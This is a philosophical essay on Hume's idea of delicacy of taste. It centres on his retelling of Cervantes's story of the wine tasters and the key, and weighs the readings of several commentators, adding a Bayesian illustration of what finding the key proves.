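# Delicacy of taste and Hume's wine-tasting story as a test of judges

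## The wine story and what Hume used it for

Delicacy of taste is David Hume's name for the ability to notice every small quality in a thing, tell those qualities apart and be affected by each of them. Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had critics and poetry mainly in mind, but he explained the idea with a story about wine. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one complains that it tastes of leather, the other that it tastes of iron. People laugh at them, but when the cask is empty, there is a key on a leather thong at the bottom. The story fills one paragraph of Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, and it seems to offer a way to find out who was right, which quarrels about taste usually lack.

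Hume wrote the essay in some haste to fill out a planned volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he had withdrawn two pieces from the volume, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, and his publisher told him that the rest was too slim to print and sell. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred corrections to the essay, mostly to the punctuation, and never changed the argument.

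### The problem of the essay

Hume starts from disagreement, which he thinks runs deeper than it looks. Everyone who speaks English praises elegance in writing and blames affectation, because praise and blame are part of what the words mean, but the same people disagree about which poems are elegant. Hume wants a standard of taste, a rule that could bring people's conflicting sentiments into agreement or, failing that, a decision that upholds one sentiment against another. He uses "sentiment" to mean a feeling, here the pleasure or displeasure a person takes in a thing.

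Some philosophers hold that no such standard is possible, and Hume sets out their case before he answers it. They distinguish judgment from sentiment. A judgment, such as one about the height of a mountain, refers to a fact outside the mind. If a thousand people hold different opinions about that height, only one can be true, and the only difficulty is finding out which. A sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. The pleasure a reader takes in a poem is real, and it does not represent anything in the poem that it could get wrong, so a thousand readers may feel a thousand different things about the poem and all be right. On this view beauty "is no quality in things themselves" and exists only in the mind that contemplates them. Looking for the real beauty of a poem would be like looking for the real sweetness of a dish that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another. Each reader should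 be content with his own feeling and not try to correct other people's. Hume remarks that common sense for once agrees with sceptical philosophy, since the proverb says that there is no disputing about tastes.

But common sense also pulls the other way. Nobody, Hume says, treats John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator of the seventeenth century, as the equal of Milton, or John Bunyan as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Anyone who did so would sound to him like a man who maintained that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. The equality of tastes is a plausible principle while two works are close in merit, and people forget it as soon as the works are far apart. (One of his two pairs has aged badly. Plenty of readers would now put the author of *The Pilgrim's Progress* well above Addison, which is a reason for some care with verdicts that seem beyond question when a critic gives them.)

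Hume agrees with the sceptics that beauty belongs to sentiment and is not a quality in the object, but he rejects their conclusion that every taste is as good as every other. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, even the worst critic says nothing false when he prefers the worse poem. Hume therefore needs grounds for preferring one person's taste to another's that do not depend on beauty being a fact about the poem, and he looks for them in the condition of the person. A man with a fever does not trust his palate, nor a man with jaundice his judgement of colours. Similarly, a reader may fail to feel what a poem is apt to make people feel because something in the reader is impaired or missing. Hume also allows that objects have qualities "fitted by nature" to produce these feelings, so a reader can overlook something that is in the poem even if its beauty is in the mind.

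By the end of the essay, Hume has described the true judge, the critic whose feelings should count, as someone with strong sense, delicacy, practice in the art, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume tells the wine story earlier to define delicacy, a quality that everyone claims to have but that, in his opinion, nobody had yet defined very accurately.

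### The story in Hume and in Cervantes

In Hume's telling, Sancho Panza, Don Quixote's squire, tells another squire that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen were once asked to judge a hogshead, a large cask, of wine thought to be excellent because it was old and of a good vintage. The first tasted it, thought it over carefully, and pronounced it "to be good, were it not for a small taste of leather". The second was just as careful and also approved the wine, but "with the reserve of a taste of iron". Everybody ridiculed them both. Then someone emptied the hogshead and found an old key with a leather thong tied to it at the bottom.

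Hume's story comes from chapter 13 of the second part of Cervantes's *Don Quixote* (1615). John Ormsby's translation, *The Ingenious Gentleman Don Quixote of La Mancha* (London, 1885), includes the chapter, which is available in Project Gutenberg's *The History of Don Quixote, Volume 2, Part 21*. The scene there is much less serious than in Hume's retelling. It is night, and while the two knights talk about their loves, the squires have gone off with a large wineskin. Sancho drinks from it for a quarter of an hour, asks whether the wine is from Ciudad Real, and learns that it is. Encouraged, he claims that he can tell a wine's country, kind, flavour and future changes just by smelling it. As proof, he tells a story about two relations on his father's side, whom he calls the best tasters La Mancha had known for many years.

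These two were given some wine from a cask and asked for their opinion of its condition and its "goodness or badness". One tasted it with the tip of his tongue, and the other only smelled it. The first said the wine tasted of iron, and the second said it tasted more strongly of cordovan, a fine soft leather. The owner protested that the cask was clean and that nothing had been added to the wine that could have given it either taste, but both men stood by what they had said. The owner later sold the wine, and the people who cleaned out the cask found a small key in it, hanging from a thong of cordovan.

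Several of the differences appear in MacLachlan's *Hume and the Standard of Taste* (1986). Hume's tasters deliberate over the wine, while in Cervantes one barely wets his tongue and the other only sniffs it. People ridicule the pair in Hume's version but not in Cervantes's. Hume's key is "old", and Cervantes's is "little". The Spanish text of *El ingenioso hidalgo Don Quijote de la Mancha*, in a Madrid edition of 1850, also has the tip of the tongue, the sniff and the small key, so these details did not originate in Ormsby's translation. In the Spanish, the second taster says that the wine tasted *more* of cordovan, a detail that is easy to miss in English. He could mean that he noticed the iron too but thought the leather stronger, or he could be correcting his relative. Hume drops the comparison and gives each man one flavour of his own.

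Cervantes's tasters also never say whether the wine is good, although that was part of the question. They only name a flavour. Hume added the favourable verdicts, each with its reservation, and this difference matters for the rest of the argument.

MacLachlan reads the original as a tall tale that invites wonder at the tasters' sensitivity for its own sake. On this reading, Hume tones down the marvel so that the case can represent taste in general, and he emphasizes the conflict of opinion because his subject is how one person's taste relates to other people's. MacLachlan is surely right about the original. Cervantes also used the joke in a short comic play, the *Entremés de la elección de los alcaldes de Daganzo*, where it is clearly not a serious example of good judgment. A villager praises one of the candidates for mayor for his palate. The candidate tastes wood, leather and iron in a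 jar of wine, and a little stick with a leather strap and a small key on it turns up at the bottom.

Ormsby's translation already contains a dispute that the key settles, between the tasters and the wine's owner. The owner has an interest in the sale, knows something about the cask, and gives reasons for his denial. Hume replaces him with mockers who give no reasons. They laugh at the kinsmen "for their judgment", and in his next paragraph Hume calls them "pretended judges". He thus turns a disagreement about what is in a barrel into one about who is fit to judge wine, which is the dispute an essay about critics needs. He also changes the timing. In Cervantes, the wine was sold long before the key appears, and the owner does not return to admit his mistake, whereas Hume has Sancho ask who laughed in the end.

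Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, draws a different moral from the verdicts themselves. If one kinsman says that the wine would be good but for the leather, and the other says the same of the iron, then each is partly wrong, because the wine contained both. Cervantes's tasters avoid this error by saying less. Shelley thinks that Hume introduced the error deliberately, to hint that the true judge is an ideal, since if even these fabulous tasters can go wrong, so can everybody. This ingenious reading explains why Hume changed the wording of the reports, which the mockery alone does not. But Hume also comments that the key "justified the verdict of Sancho's kinsmen", which would be an odd way to describe verdicts that he had rewritten to make them false.

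Both readings assume that Hume changed the story on purpose. He may have misremembered it, given how fast he wrote, or followed a loose translation, though he does not name one. In his preface to *The History of Don Quixote, Vol. I, Complete*, Ormsby reviews the English versions in print when Hume wrote, from Thomas Shelton's of 1612 and 1620 to Tobias Smollett's of 1755. They include one by John Phillips (1687) that Ormsby calls a travesty and one by Peter Motteux (1712) that he thinks worse than worthless. An old key in place of a little one could easily be a slip. The verdicts and the mockery are harder to explain as mistakes, since Hume relies on both as soon as he begins to apply the story.

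### Three kinds of claim

In Hume's version, the first kinsman makes three claims in one sentence, and they need separate names because different evidence bears on each. The claim that the wine has "a small taste of leather" is a detection claim, a claim that some quality is present. The words "were it not for" add a fault claim, that this quality makes the wine worse. The term "fault claim" also covers claims that a quality makes a thing better. The claim that the wine is "good" is an overall verdict, a judgment of the thing as a whole. In Cervantes's version, the tasters make only detection claims.

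A detection claim falls on the side of judgment in the sceptics' division, because whether the wine has taken up something from a piece of leather does not depend on whether anyone enjoys it. A fault claim is harder to place. Hume believed that there were general rules about what pleases and displeases, but he never stated a clear example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies one from the story: an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. Stated this way, the fault claim is about how a taste affects drinkers' pleasure, and only experience of what drinkers enjoy could support it. It can be false even when the detection claim is true. For example, a visitor who has never tried retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of pine resin, may correctly report the resin and call it a defect, although other drinkers order the wine for that taste.

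An overall verdict has to weigh such things against each other. Hume faults the Italian poet Ariosto, who wrote *Orlando Furioso*, for improbable fictions, a bizarre mixture of the serious and the comic, and a story that keeps breaking off, but says he still pleases through the force and clearness of his expression and the variety of his inventions. Two critics could agree that the story keeps breaking off and that this is a blemish, yet rank the poem differently. Hume also admits that if readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults, "they cannot be faults", whatever the rules of criticism had laid down. Readers' enjoyment could therefore show that the interruptions are not a fault, but it could not show that the story is uninterrupted.

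The example is odd because nobody in Hume's story speaks against the wine as a whole, whereas the essay began with a quarrel over overall verdicts, Ogilby against Milton. The wine had a high reputation, and both kinsmen called it good. Hume does not say why the others mocked the kinsmen. Perhaps the mockers could taste nothing wrong, or perhaps it amused them that two experts had complained of two different things. Either way, the quarrel is over the reservations. Hume will get from reservations to overall verdicts by comparing the key with the general rules of criticism.

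## What delicacy of taste consists of

In the paragraph after the wine story, Hume defines delicacy as having organs "so fine, as to allow nothing to escape them" and also "so exact as to perceive every ingredient in the composition". The qualities that please or displease us often occur in small amounts, and several often occur together. A person without such organs may therefore fail to notice a quality because there is so little of it, or may be unable to separate it from the others.

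A person can have either fineness or exactness of taste without the other. Someone eating a soup may notice that it differs slightly from last week's without being able to say that the cook has added nutmeg. His palate is fine enough to register the nutmeg but not exact enough to identify it. Another person might recognize nutmeg at once on a spoon but fail to notice it in a soup with onions and pepper. Hume does not mention it, but exactness presumably also rules out tasting things that are not there, since a man who claimed to taste everything would let nothing escape him.

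Hume also requires feeling. We learn which qualities please or displease from cases in which each occurs alone and in a high degree. If someone feels no "sensible delight or uneasiness" at the same quality when it is weaker and mixed with others, Hume denies that he has delicacy. So a kinsman with delicacy must both detect the taste of leather and be bothered by it.

This is why Hume says that strong flavours are no trial of a good palate. Almost anyone can taste a spoonful of salt, so it cannot separate a good palate from an ordinary one. He compares the palate with the eye, which is finer the smaller the objects it can see. Hume asks for a mixture of small ingredients in which the taster is "still sensible of each part". A cask of good wine with a little iron and leather in it is such a mixture, and it tests exactness as well as fineness, whereas a trace of iron in plain water would test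 only fineness.

### How practice sharpens it

Hume thinks that people naturally differ widely in delicacy, but that nothing improves it more than practice in a particular art. A newcomer's feeling about a poem is obscure and confused, and he can say only hesitantly that the whole thing is beautiful or ugly. With experience, he begins to perceive the beauties and defects of each part, tell one kind from another, and give each suitable praise or blame. He starts with an overall verdict and only later learns to make the detection claims and fault claims that could support it. Hume also wants critics to read any important work more than once, because a first reading goes by in a "flutter or hurry of thought" and some showy beauties please at first but soon pall.

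Hume does not explain how repetition has this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that experience with a kind of thing gives people expectations about it. A taster who has drunk a lot of red wine expects it to smell of fruit and not to taste of leather or iron. He notices leather or missing fruit as though he were reasoning from a rule, even if he has never put the rule into words. A sensitive tongue alone would not let him notice that the fruit is missing, because he also has to know that it ought to be there.

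### Perception or imagination

On the most common reading of Hume's definition, delicacy is simply keen perception. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Paul Guyer's phrase for it, "perfection of perceptual discrimination", and names Peter Jones, Stephanie Ross and Shelley as others who read Hume this way. The comparison with the eye fits this reading, and so does the wine story, since the kinsmen's skill is picking out flavours that other people miss.

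If this reading is right, we can test delicacy without asking people what they like. A tester could pour several glasses of the same wine, put a little iron in one, and ask the taster which it is. Someone who enjoyed the taste of iron could do as well as someone who hated it, and so could someone with no interest in wine.

Windsor thinks this leaves out most of what a critic of the arts does. His first objection is that a reader cannot sense the "ingredients" of a poem as a taster senses the iron in the wine. Suppose a reader notices that a poem's tone turns from affection to mockery halfway through. She sees only marks on a page, so to find the mockery she has to imagine someone speaking and work out what the speaker means. A reader with a duller imagination could look at the same marks at length without finding it.

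Windsor makes the same point about music, using a passage from Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. In it, a musician whose ear becomes more delicate every day forms the notion of a perfect octave, without being able to say where his standard comes from. Windsor takes this to mean that a delicate ear hears the octave in the music and not only the separate sounds. This passage seems to be weaker evidence than the poem, because Hume's musician goes on correcting himself "even when the subject fails him". He seems to be imagining an octave truer than any he can check, rather than hearing one in a piece of music.

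Hume introduces the wine story to define "delicacy of imagination", which he says people need to feel the finer emotions. Gracyk (2011) argues in *Delicacy in Hume's Theory of Taste* that this delicacy is distinct from delicacy of perception, and concludes that Hume has unresolved difficulties in defending a standard of taste.

Windsor's other objection concerns feeling. A critic has to respond to what he finds with fitting approval or blame. For Hume, a response is fitting if people naturally tend to feel that way about the quality, and as with any claim that something is a fault, only people's feelings can show whether they do. Anyone testing a critic's delicacy would therefore have to ask for his judgments of taste and would need an independent way of knowing which were right. Otherwise, the tester would be choosing good critics by their agreement with good critics, which is the charge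 of circularity that Windsor goes on to answer. He raises this difficulty for poems and paintings, not for the bare taste of leather in wine.

A defender of the perceptual reading could reply that feeling is only a symptom of perceiving. If a man dislikes a strong taste of leather but shows no unease at a weak one, he has most likely not tasted the weak one. Hume himself does not distinguish the two when he describes a bad critic who "did not perceive or feel" the influence of a principle. Windsor comes close to agreeing, saying there is nothing delicate about the sentiment apart from the perception that causes it.

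But a proofreader may notice every clumsy repetition in a novel and feel nothing about any of them. Gatti (2023), in *Il gusto come esperienza nell'estetica di David Hume*, distinguishes approval, a cognitive judgment mainly about a work's form, from appreciation, in which the critic also feels the emotions that the work conveys. The proofreader could accurately approve or disapprove of the novel's style without appreciating anything in it. On the perceptual reading, she has all the delicacy that the task requires, which is hard to reconcile with Hume's requirement that the critic feel delight or uneasiness.

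Hume seems to require both noticing and feeling. If so, a test of noticing alone can count more decisively against a judge than in his favour. A taster who cannot pick out the glass with iron in it lacks delicacy for iron on either reading. If he can pick it out, he has shown everything required on the perceptual reading, but a critic who did the equivalent with a poem would have shown only part of what Windsor is looking for.

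### The flavour that each kinsman missed

Hume tells the story to explain what it is to let nothing escape, but neither kinsman quite passes that test. Each man apparently missed one of the two flavours, since his verdict leaves it out. Perhaps the second man tasted the leather and didn't mention it, but the first man's wording makes it harder to explain his omission of the iron in the same way.

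Jeffrey Wieand, whose view Shelley reports and disputes, thinks that the kinsmen have delicacy but failed to use it on this occasion. He distinguishes having the qualities of a true judge from exercising them, so on his view a true judge can sometimes be wrong. Hume gives the idea some support. He compares the finer emotions to small springs, which the least hindrance from outside or disorder within can disturb, and he says that anyone who wants to test the force of a beauty needs a calm mind, a suitable time and place, and proper attention. Both men took their time, so carelessness was not the trouble, but a slight cold might have been enough to hide the iron. Wieand's explanation is possible, but the story describes only one cask, so we can't tell whether the man who missed the iron did so just this once or can never taste it.

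Shelley prefers the less flattering reading, that the two men lack delicacy. Hume defines delicate organs as ones that let nothing escape them, but each man missed something, and Hume describes no other tasting that would show they usually do better. Shelley also points out that Hume calls the qualities of a true judge "perfections", which Shelley takes to be qualities a person has completely or not at all. No human critic notices everything, so this argument also implies that true judges are ideal.

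Part of this argument rests on the doubtful claim that Hume never says the kinsmen possess delicacy. Hume contrasts the kinsmen with the "pretended judges" who had condemned them, and then says that if nobody had emptied the cask, "the taste of the one was still equally delicate" and that of the other just as dull. Windsor takes "the one" to mean the kinsmen, and it is hard to see who else it could mean. Hume also says that men of delicate taste are rare but easy to distinguish in society, which would be odd if he thought such people could not exist.

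A simpler way to keep both the strict definition and the praise of the kinsmen is to suppose that delicacy comes in degrees. Hume's definition would then describe the highest degree, and the kinsmen would come close to it. Similarly, people call a table flat even though they know a microscope would show bumps.

Hume often writes as if delicacy were a matter of degree. Even without any rules of criticism, he says, "the different degrees of taste would still have subsisted". He says that people differ widely by nature "in point of delicacy", and that with practice the organ "acquires greater perfection in its operations", which could not happen if perfection were all or nothing. He had already made a similar point about judgment in *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion* (1741), borrowing the French writer Fontenelle's comparison with clocks, in which the most ordinary clock can tell the hours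 but only the most elaborate can mark the minutes and seconds.

Some of Hume's other phrases fit less well with the idea that delicacy comes in degrees. He describes a critic who "has no delicacy", and he says that the defeated critic lacks the delicacy to be sensible of "every beauty and every blemish", a standard that the kinsmen would also fail. But "no delicacy" may just mean too little, as when people say that a man has no patience. On balance the text supports the idea of degrees, although commentators still disagree about whether true judges are ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Timothy Costelloe on Shelley's side of that dispute and Guyer, Ross and others against him.

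Although delicacy comes in degrees, the two kinsmen can't be ranked by it, because one is better at detecting leather and the other at detecting iron. Nor does a high degree of delicacy make a judge infallible. This matters to Shelley, who argues that if every true judge could be wrong in some case, their joint verdict could also be wrong and so could not be the standard of taste. His solution relies on ideal judges, but he admits that they deliver no actual verdicts and so settle no actual disputes. Fallible judges can deliver verdicts, and in the story the two men's combined reports were more complete than either man's alone. Someone who believed only what both men said would have dismissed both the leather and the iron. If Hume's joint verdict is to benefit from having several judges, it has to draw on what each of them notices and not just on the points where they already agree.

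### Fine taste and touchiness

In his 1741 essay, Hume distinguishes delicacy of taste from delicacy of passion, an extreme sensitivity to the accidents of one's own life. Someone with delicacy of passion is overjoyed at good news and crushed by bad. A small favour wins his friendship, and the smallest injury makes him resentful. Hume says delicacy of taste "very much resembles" this, but it responds to beauty and ugliness rather than to good and bad fortune. Someone with delicacy of taste feels every part of a poem, is as disgusted by the careless passages as he is pleased by the masterly ones, and finds rude conversation a punishment.

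Windsor reports Peter Kivy's suggestion that, given this resemblance, people with a generally sensitive emotional nature are likely to have sensitive taste as well. If so, a tester could identify people with delicate taste by how they take an insult or a piece of luck, without relying on their opinions of art. Windsor replies that delicacy of passion is a strong reaction to events, not an ability to notice them. A man who is easily upset needs no special perception to notice that he has lost his job. Windsor adds that Hume recommends cultivating taste as a consolation for people with delicate passions, which suggests that they do not already have delicate taste.

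Another remark in Hume's essay counts against Kivy even more directly. Hume says that a sensitive temper determines how much someone relishes "obvious beauties, which strike the senses". In the liberal arts, he says, fine taste depends so much on strong sense that the two are inseparable, because the critic has to take in many views, compare many circumstances and know a good deal about human nature. By this account, someone who weeps easily at a play might judge it poorly, even if he is an excellent judge of sunsets.

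Delicacy of taste and delicacy of passion both enlarge "the sphere both of our happiness and misery", yet Hume thinks that everyone should want to cultivate the first and cure the second. He reasons that we have little control over good and bad luck, and that great pains are more common than great pleasures, so a man of delicate passions suffers more than he enjoys. Such a man is also apt to do rash things that he cannot undo. But we can mostly choose our books, amusements and company, so a man of taste can arrange to meet more of what pleases him than of what does not. Hume first claims that cultivating taste cures delicacy of passion, by strengthening the judgment until many upsets look trivial. He then decides that he has "gone too far", and says that taste improves our feeling for the tender passions while making the mind incapable of the rougher ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's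 *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions* describes the contrast as between violent passions and calm states that people can cultivate and hold to standards.

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume similarly prefers a delicate taste for wit or beauty to a delicate palate. He says a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to a man and his friends, whereas a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable because it is the source of "the finest and most innocent enjoyments". He does not explain the inconvenience, but the story of Sancho's kinsmen suggests an example, since mentioning a taste of leather could spoil a wine that others were enjoying.

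It is less clear that taste in the arts escapes the same complaint. A reader can close a bad book and a drinker can put down a bad glass, so the two don't differ much in how well they can avoid what displeases them. The man of taste in the 1741 essay has little enjoyment except among a few select companions, because he feels too keenly how far everyone else falls short. Hume counts this in favour of taste because he thinks a man with few friends loves them better, but the many people whose company bores him might call it a great inconvenience. Hume says that all mankind agrees that delicacy of taste is desirable. He needs something like that agreement if people are to defer to critics who have delicate taste, but he gives no evidence for it beyond the pleasures such taste brings.

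Hume does not think that more feeling is always better, even in taste. Some modern readers of ancient poetry are shocked to find princesses carrying water from the spring, which Hume calls "false delicacy". Such a reader's detection claim is correct, since the detail really is in the poem. His fault claim is wrong because he is disgusted by a harmless difference in manners. A practised critic, as Hume describes him, feels the degree and kind of pleasure or displeasure that each part is naturally suited to produce, so he would feel no displeasure at this detail.

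## What finding the key proves and what it leaves open

Finding the key could silence the mockers, which nothing the kinsmen said had done, because it was independent evidence for their reports. The key was in the cask before either man tasted the wine, so their reports could not have influenced it, and neither knew it was there. Each had also named a particular flavour, and a key on a leather thong would account for both leather and iron. Anyone could see the key, so even a bystander with a heavy cold, or one who had never drunk wine, could check the reports without relying on anybody's palate.

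The key revealed a fact about the wine that did not depend on the judges' opinions and was hidden until they had reported. It would be much weaker evidence if it lacked any of these features, or if the judges had been less specific. If someone had dropped the key in after the tasting, it would have had nothing to do with what the men tasted. (Hume doesn't say when it fell in, but the story only works if it was before the tasting.) If the men had complained only that the wine was a little off, a rag or a dead mouse would have seemed to confirm their complaint just as well. And if the only confirmation had come from another taster who also found leather, the people who mocked the judges could have mocked him too.

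### How far one cask should move a bystander

A bystander can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how confident he should now be that the kinsmen can really taste. He starts with a prior, the probability he would have given that claim before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the case of the kinsman who reported leather. Suppose the bystander thinks that one in five self-declared wine judges is discerning and the rest are pretenders, so his prior that this kinsman is discerning is 0.2. When there is leather in a cask, a discerning taster reports it with probability 0.6, because good tasters sometimes miss things, as the other kinsman apparently missed the leather. A pretender names leather with probability 0.05, by guessing.

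Now imagine 100 tasters trying the cask with the key in it. Twenty are discerning, and 12 of them report leather. Eighty are pretenders, and 4 of them report it. That makes 16 reports of leather, 12 of them from discerning tasters, so the chance that a man who reported leather is discerning is 12 in 16, or 0.75. As a formula:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

Discerning tasters make this report 12 times as often as pretenders do (0.6 divided by 0.05, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio). The odds that the man was discerning started at 1 to 4, and multiplying by 12 raises them to 3 to 1.

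Suppose instead that pretenders complain of leather with probability 0.3. Then 24 of the 80 pretenders report it, alongside the same 12 discerning tasters, and the chance that someone who reports leather is discerning rises only from 0.2 to 12 in 36, or about 0.33. The discerning tasters are as good as before, but their report is weaker evidence of discernment because so many pretenders make it too.

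By the same arithmetic, the mockers were more reasonable than Hume suggests. Suppose that leather gets into one cask in a hundred, and that a discerning taster never reports it in a clean one. In 10,000 tastings of different casks, discerning tasters would report leather 12 times and pretenders 400 times. Before anyone looked into the cask, a man who complained of leather would therefore have had about a 3% chance of being discerning, and his complaint would have been a fair reason to think less of him. Finding the key rules out the 396 reports that pretenders would have made about clean casks, leaving 12 reports from discerning tasters and 4 from pretenders.

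Finding the key is also weaker evidence against those who noticed nothing than it is for the kinsman. In the original example, 8 discerning tasters and 76 pretenders fail to mention leather, so silence halves a taster's chance of being discerning, from 0.2 to about 0.1. That is hardly enough to expose him as a fraud. Each kinsman's chance should also fall somewhat, since each failed to mention one of the two flavours. If the same probabilities hold for iron, and noticing one flavour has no effect on noticing the other, the man who reported leather but not iron has about a 0.56 chance of being discerning, rather than 0.75.

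### Luck, a glimpse of the key, and a habit of complaining

The example already allows for lucky guesses by 4 of the pretenders, but even a small risk that the answer had leaked would weaken the evidence more. Suppose that one pretender in ten had seen the key or heard about it, and so was sure to say leather. Then about 12 of the 80 pretenders would say leather instead of 4, and the probability that the kinsman is discerning would drop to about 0.51. The reports in the story make a leak unlikely, since a man who had seen a key on a leather thong would probably have mentioned both leather and iron. The owner is also an unlikely source in Cervantes's version, where he insists that the cask was clean.

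A habit of complaining is harder to rule out. Anyone can praise a wine with a high reputation, and finding fault with it is an easy way to look like an expert. A habitual complainer would still have to name leather, but he might if leather were a stock complaint. With modern red wine, a pretender who called every old bottle leathery would often have been right. The review *Tasting the terroir of wine yeast innovation* reports that *Brettanomyces*, a yeast that contaminates winery equipment such as oak barrels, produces compounds that give wine a leathery, medicinal or metallic aroma. *Brettanomyces*, a guide from the Australian Wine Research Institute, says that as late as the 1990s probably all red wine had some of this character.

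It is also unclear whether anyone could have tasted the thong. The key shows that there was leather in the wine, but tasters can detect a substance only above a certain concentration, which depends on the wine. For 4-ethylphenol, the main compound behind the yeast's smell, AWRI measured a threshold of 368 micrograms per litre in Australian Cabernet Sauvignon and 569 in a heavily oaked one. If the thong had given off too little for anyone to taste, a discerning taster would have been no more likely to report leather than a pretender. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the key would leave the bystander's estimate at 0.2. So if Cervantes's version is a tall tale, as MacLachlan thinks, its exaggerations count against the tasters, because the less wine they needed to find the leather, the more a listener should suspect that they guessed.

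None of these doubts defeats the evidence from the key, but settling them takes repeated trials in which the tester also counts false alarms. After one cask, it is reasonable to think the kinsmen probably have good palates, but not to be very confident of it.

### Having a delicate palate and proving it

Hume says that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the hogshead, and that it would only have been harder to prove their superiority "to the conviction of every by-stander".

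Hume separates having a skill from being able to show it. A delicate palate is a lasting ability to notice what is in different wines, and the kinsmen had it or lacked it before anyone looked into the cask. Similarly, a woman who can hear that a piano is slightly flat keeps that ability in a village without a tuning fork, though she has no way to convince neighbours who hear nothing wrong. In the example, the bystander's estimate fell from 0.2 to 0.03 and then rose to 0.75 because the bystander's information changed, while the kinsman's palate stayed the same.

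A taster can also be proved right without having the skill. In the example, finding the key vindicates 16 tasters, but four of them are pretenders, and this one test doesn't distinguish them from the other 12.

Sverdlik (1986), in *Hume's Key and Aesthetic Rationality*, thinks Hume must mean something stronger. The key was in the cask whether or not anybody found it, so he finds the remark almost trivial on the narrow reading. He takes Hume to mean that people can establish who has the better taste even where no outside evidence could exist, though perhaps with difficulty. Hume's wording gives this some support, since he says the proof would have been more difficult, not impossible. The kinsmen could have had the mockers taste the wine again slowly, or compare it with the same wine from another cask, until a few of them noticed the leather themselves.

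But the narrow reading is less trivial than Sverdlik makes it sound. Hume is arguing against people who hold that all sentiments are equally right. They could admit that the kinsmen were right about the cask and still deny that their taste was better than the mockers' before the key appeared. Hume's remark contradicts that denial, but it leaves open how we could tell whose taste is better if there were nothing to find. Another commentator, Marcus Hester, makes roughly this complaint. According to Sverdlik, Hester objected that the story begs the question by assuming a key that somebody could discover.

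### Tastes with no key behind them

Hester's complaint is serious because much of what tasters and critics report can't be confirmed by finding an object like the key. Suppose, Sverdlik says, that the kinsmen had found the wine fruity. There would have been no peach at the bottom of the cask to confirm it. Many different vintages might produce a fruity wine, so anyone checking could only taste it again more carefully. Similarly, a ham can taste smoky although nobody smoked it. Sverdlik calls such descriptions phenomenological, meaning that they describe how a thing seems to the person experiencing it and imply nothing about how it came to be that way.

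Sverdlik's example from the arts is a critic who calls a Scarlatti sonata bittersweet. If a letter turned up in which Scarlatti said he meant the piece to be cheerful, the critic could still answer that it sounds bittersweet. Sverdlik adds, following Harold Osborne, that critics often have to judge how a whole work is organized or what impression it makes, and that picking out a trace of leather is poor training for this.

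"A taste of leather" can be this kind of description too. As *Brettanomyces* shows, a wine can have the leathery and metallic notes the kinsmen reported without containing any leather or metal. Finding the key strongly supported their reports, but finding nothing at the bottom of the cask would have made them only somewhat less likely to be right. It would not have refuted the kinsmen, who could still have said truthfully that the wine tasted of leather to them and that they had never claimed to know why.

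Chemistry makes the test fairer, at least for wine, because a laboratory can measure 4-ethylphenol whether or not anyone can see what produced it. AWRI quite often receives samples that a winemaker suspects of *Brettanomyces* and finds none of its character in them. The real cause may be smoke taint, slight oxidation or sulphur compounds that smell of sweat or rotting onions. A measurement can then prove the winemaker wrong about the yeast, though he may still be right that the wine smells unpleasantly of sweat. The laboratory can test his claim because it goes beyond how the wine smells to him, whereas a critic who calls a sonata bittersweet usually claims only that it sounds that way to him.

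Sverdlik concludes that the story was never really about outside evidence, and that accepted rules of criticism serve the same purpose as the key. He is right that little in a sonata corresponds to a key. But his conclusion seems too hasty as a reading of the story itself, because the discovery of the key, rather than an appeal to a rule, ended the laughter at the tasters.

### From tasting leather to finding fault with it

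Even if the key convinces everyone that the wine tastes slightly of leather and iron, it doesn't settle whether the kinsmen were right that these tastes are faults and that the wine is good overall.

A cousin at the same tasting might also report leather but think it improves the wine. Finding the key would support the cousin's report as much as the kinsmen's. The key was equally likely to be there whether leather improves wine or spoils it, so by Bayes' rule finding it doesn't change the odds between the two opinions. The key also doesn't support the kinsmen's overall verdict that the wine is good, since a key could just as easily be in a cask of vinegar.

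Sverdlik points out that the mockers could concede that the wine tastes slightly of leather and iron, but still argue that these tastes are not defects, or even that they are "interesting". He regards this as the decisive reason against treating the key as a model for settling disputes about beauty, because such disputes are mainly about whether a quality is a virtue and much less about whether it is present. He goes too far in making the wine's overall merit part of the quarrel, but the tasters' reservations are enough to show that finding a quality does not prove it is a defect. Disagreements of this kind are familiar in the arts. Sverdlik mentions Shakespeare, who neglected the unities (the rules, credited to Aristotle, that confine a play to one action, place and day), and the composer Steve Reich, who rejected musical drama. An admirer of *The Winter's Tale* can agree with a critic that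 the play skips sixteen years without considering this a defect.

The key makes it likelier that the kinsmen are discerning. This would indirectly support their opinion of the leather if discerning people are better judges of what is good, but that assumption is weak. The philosopher Malcolm Budd, quoted in Aesthetics Today's *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), sees no reason why two people who both meet Hume's conditions for a true judge should feel the same about a work. Two tasters with equally fine palates might disagree about whether they like leather. Shelley replied to objections of this sort in 2013, holding that true judges never disagree. That may be defensible if true judges are ideal beings, as Shelley believes, but it does not help with the kinsmen, who are ordinary men.

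Sverdlik raises a related doubt about whether a better qualified person is at least more likely to be right. This assumes that opinions converge smoothly as people become better qualified, but Sverdlik points out that a little more experience often overturns a person's earlier views. Someone who gets to know classical music slightly better may decide that Tchaikovsky, whom he used to think great, is meretricious, and Sverdlik's point leaves room for him to change his mind again later. This problem doesn't arise with detecting leather, because being better at it just means being right more often.

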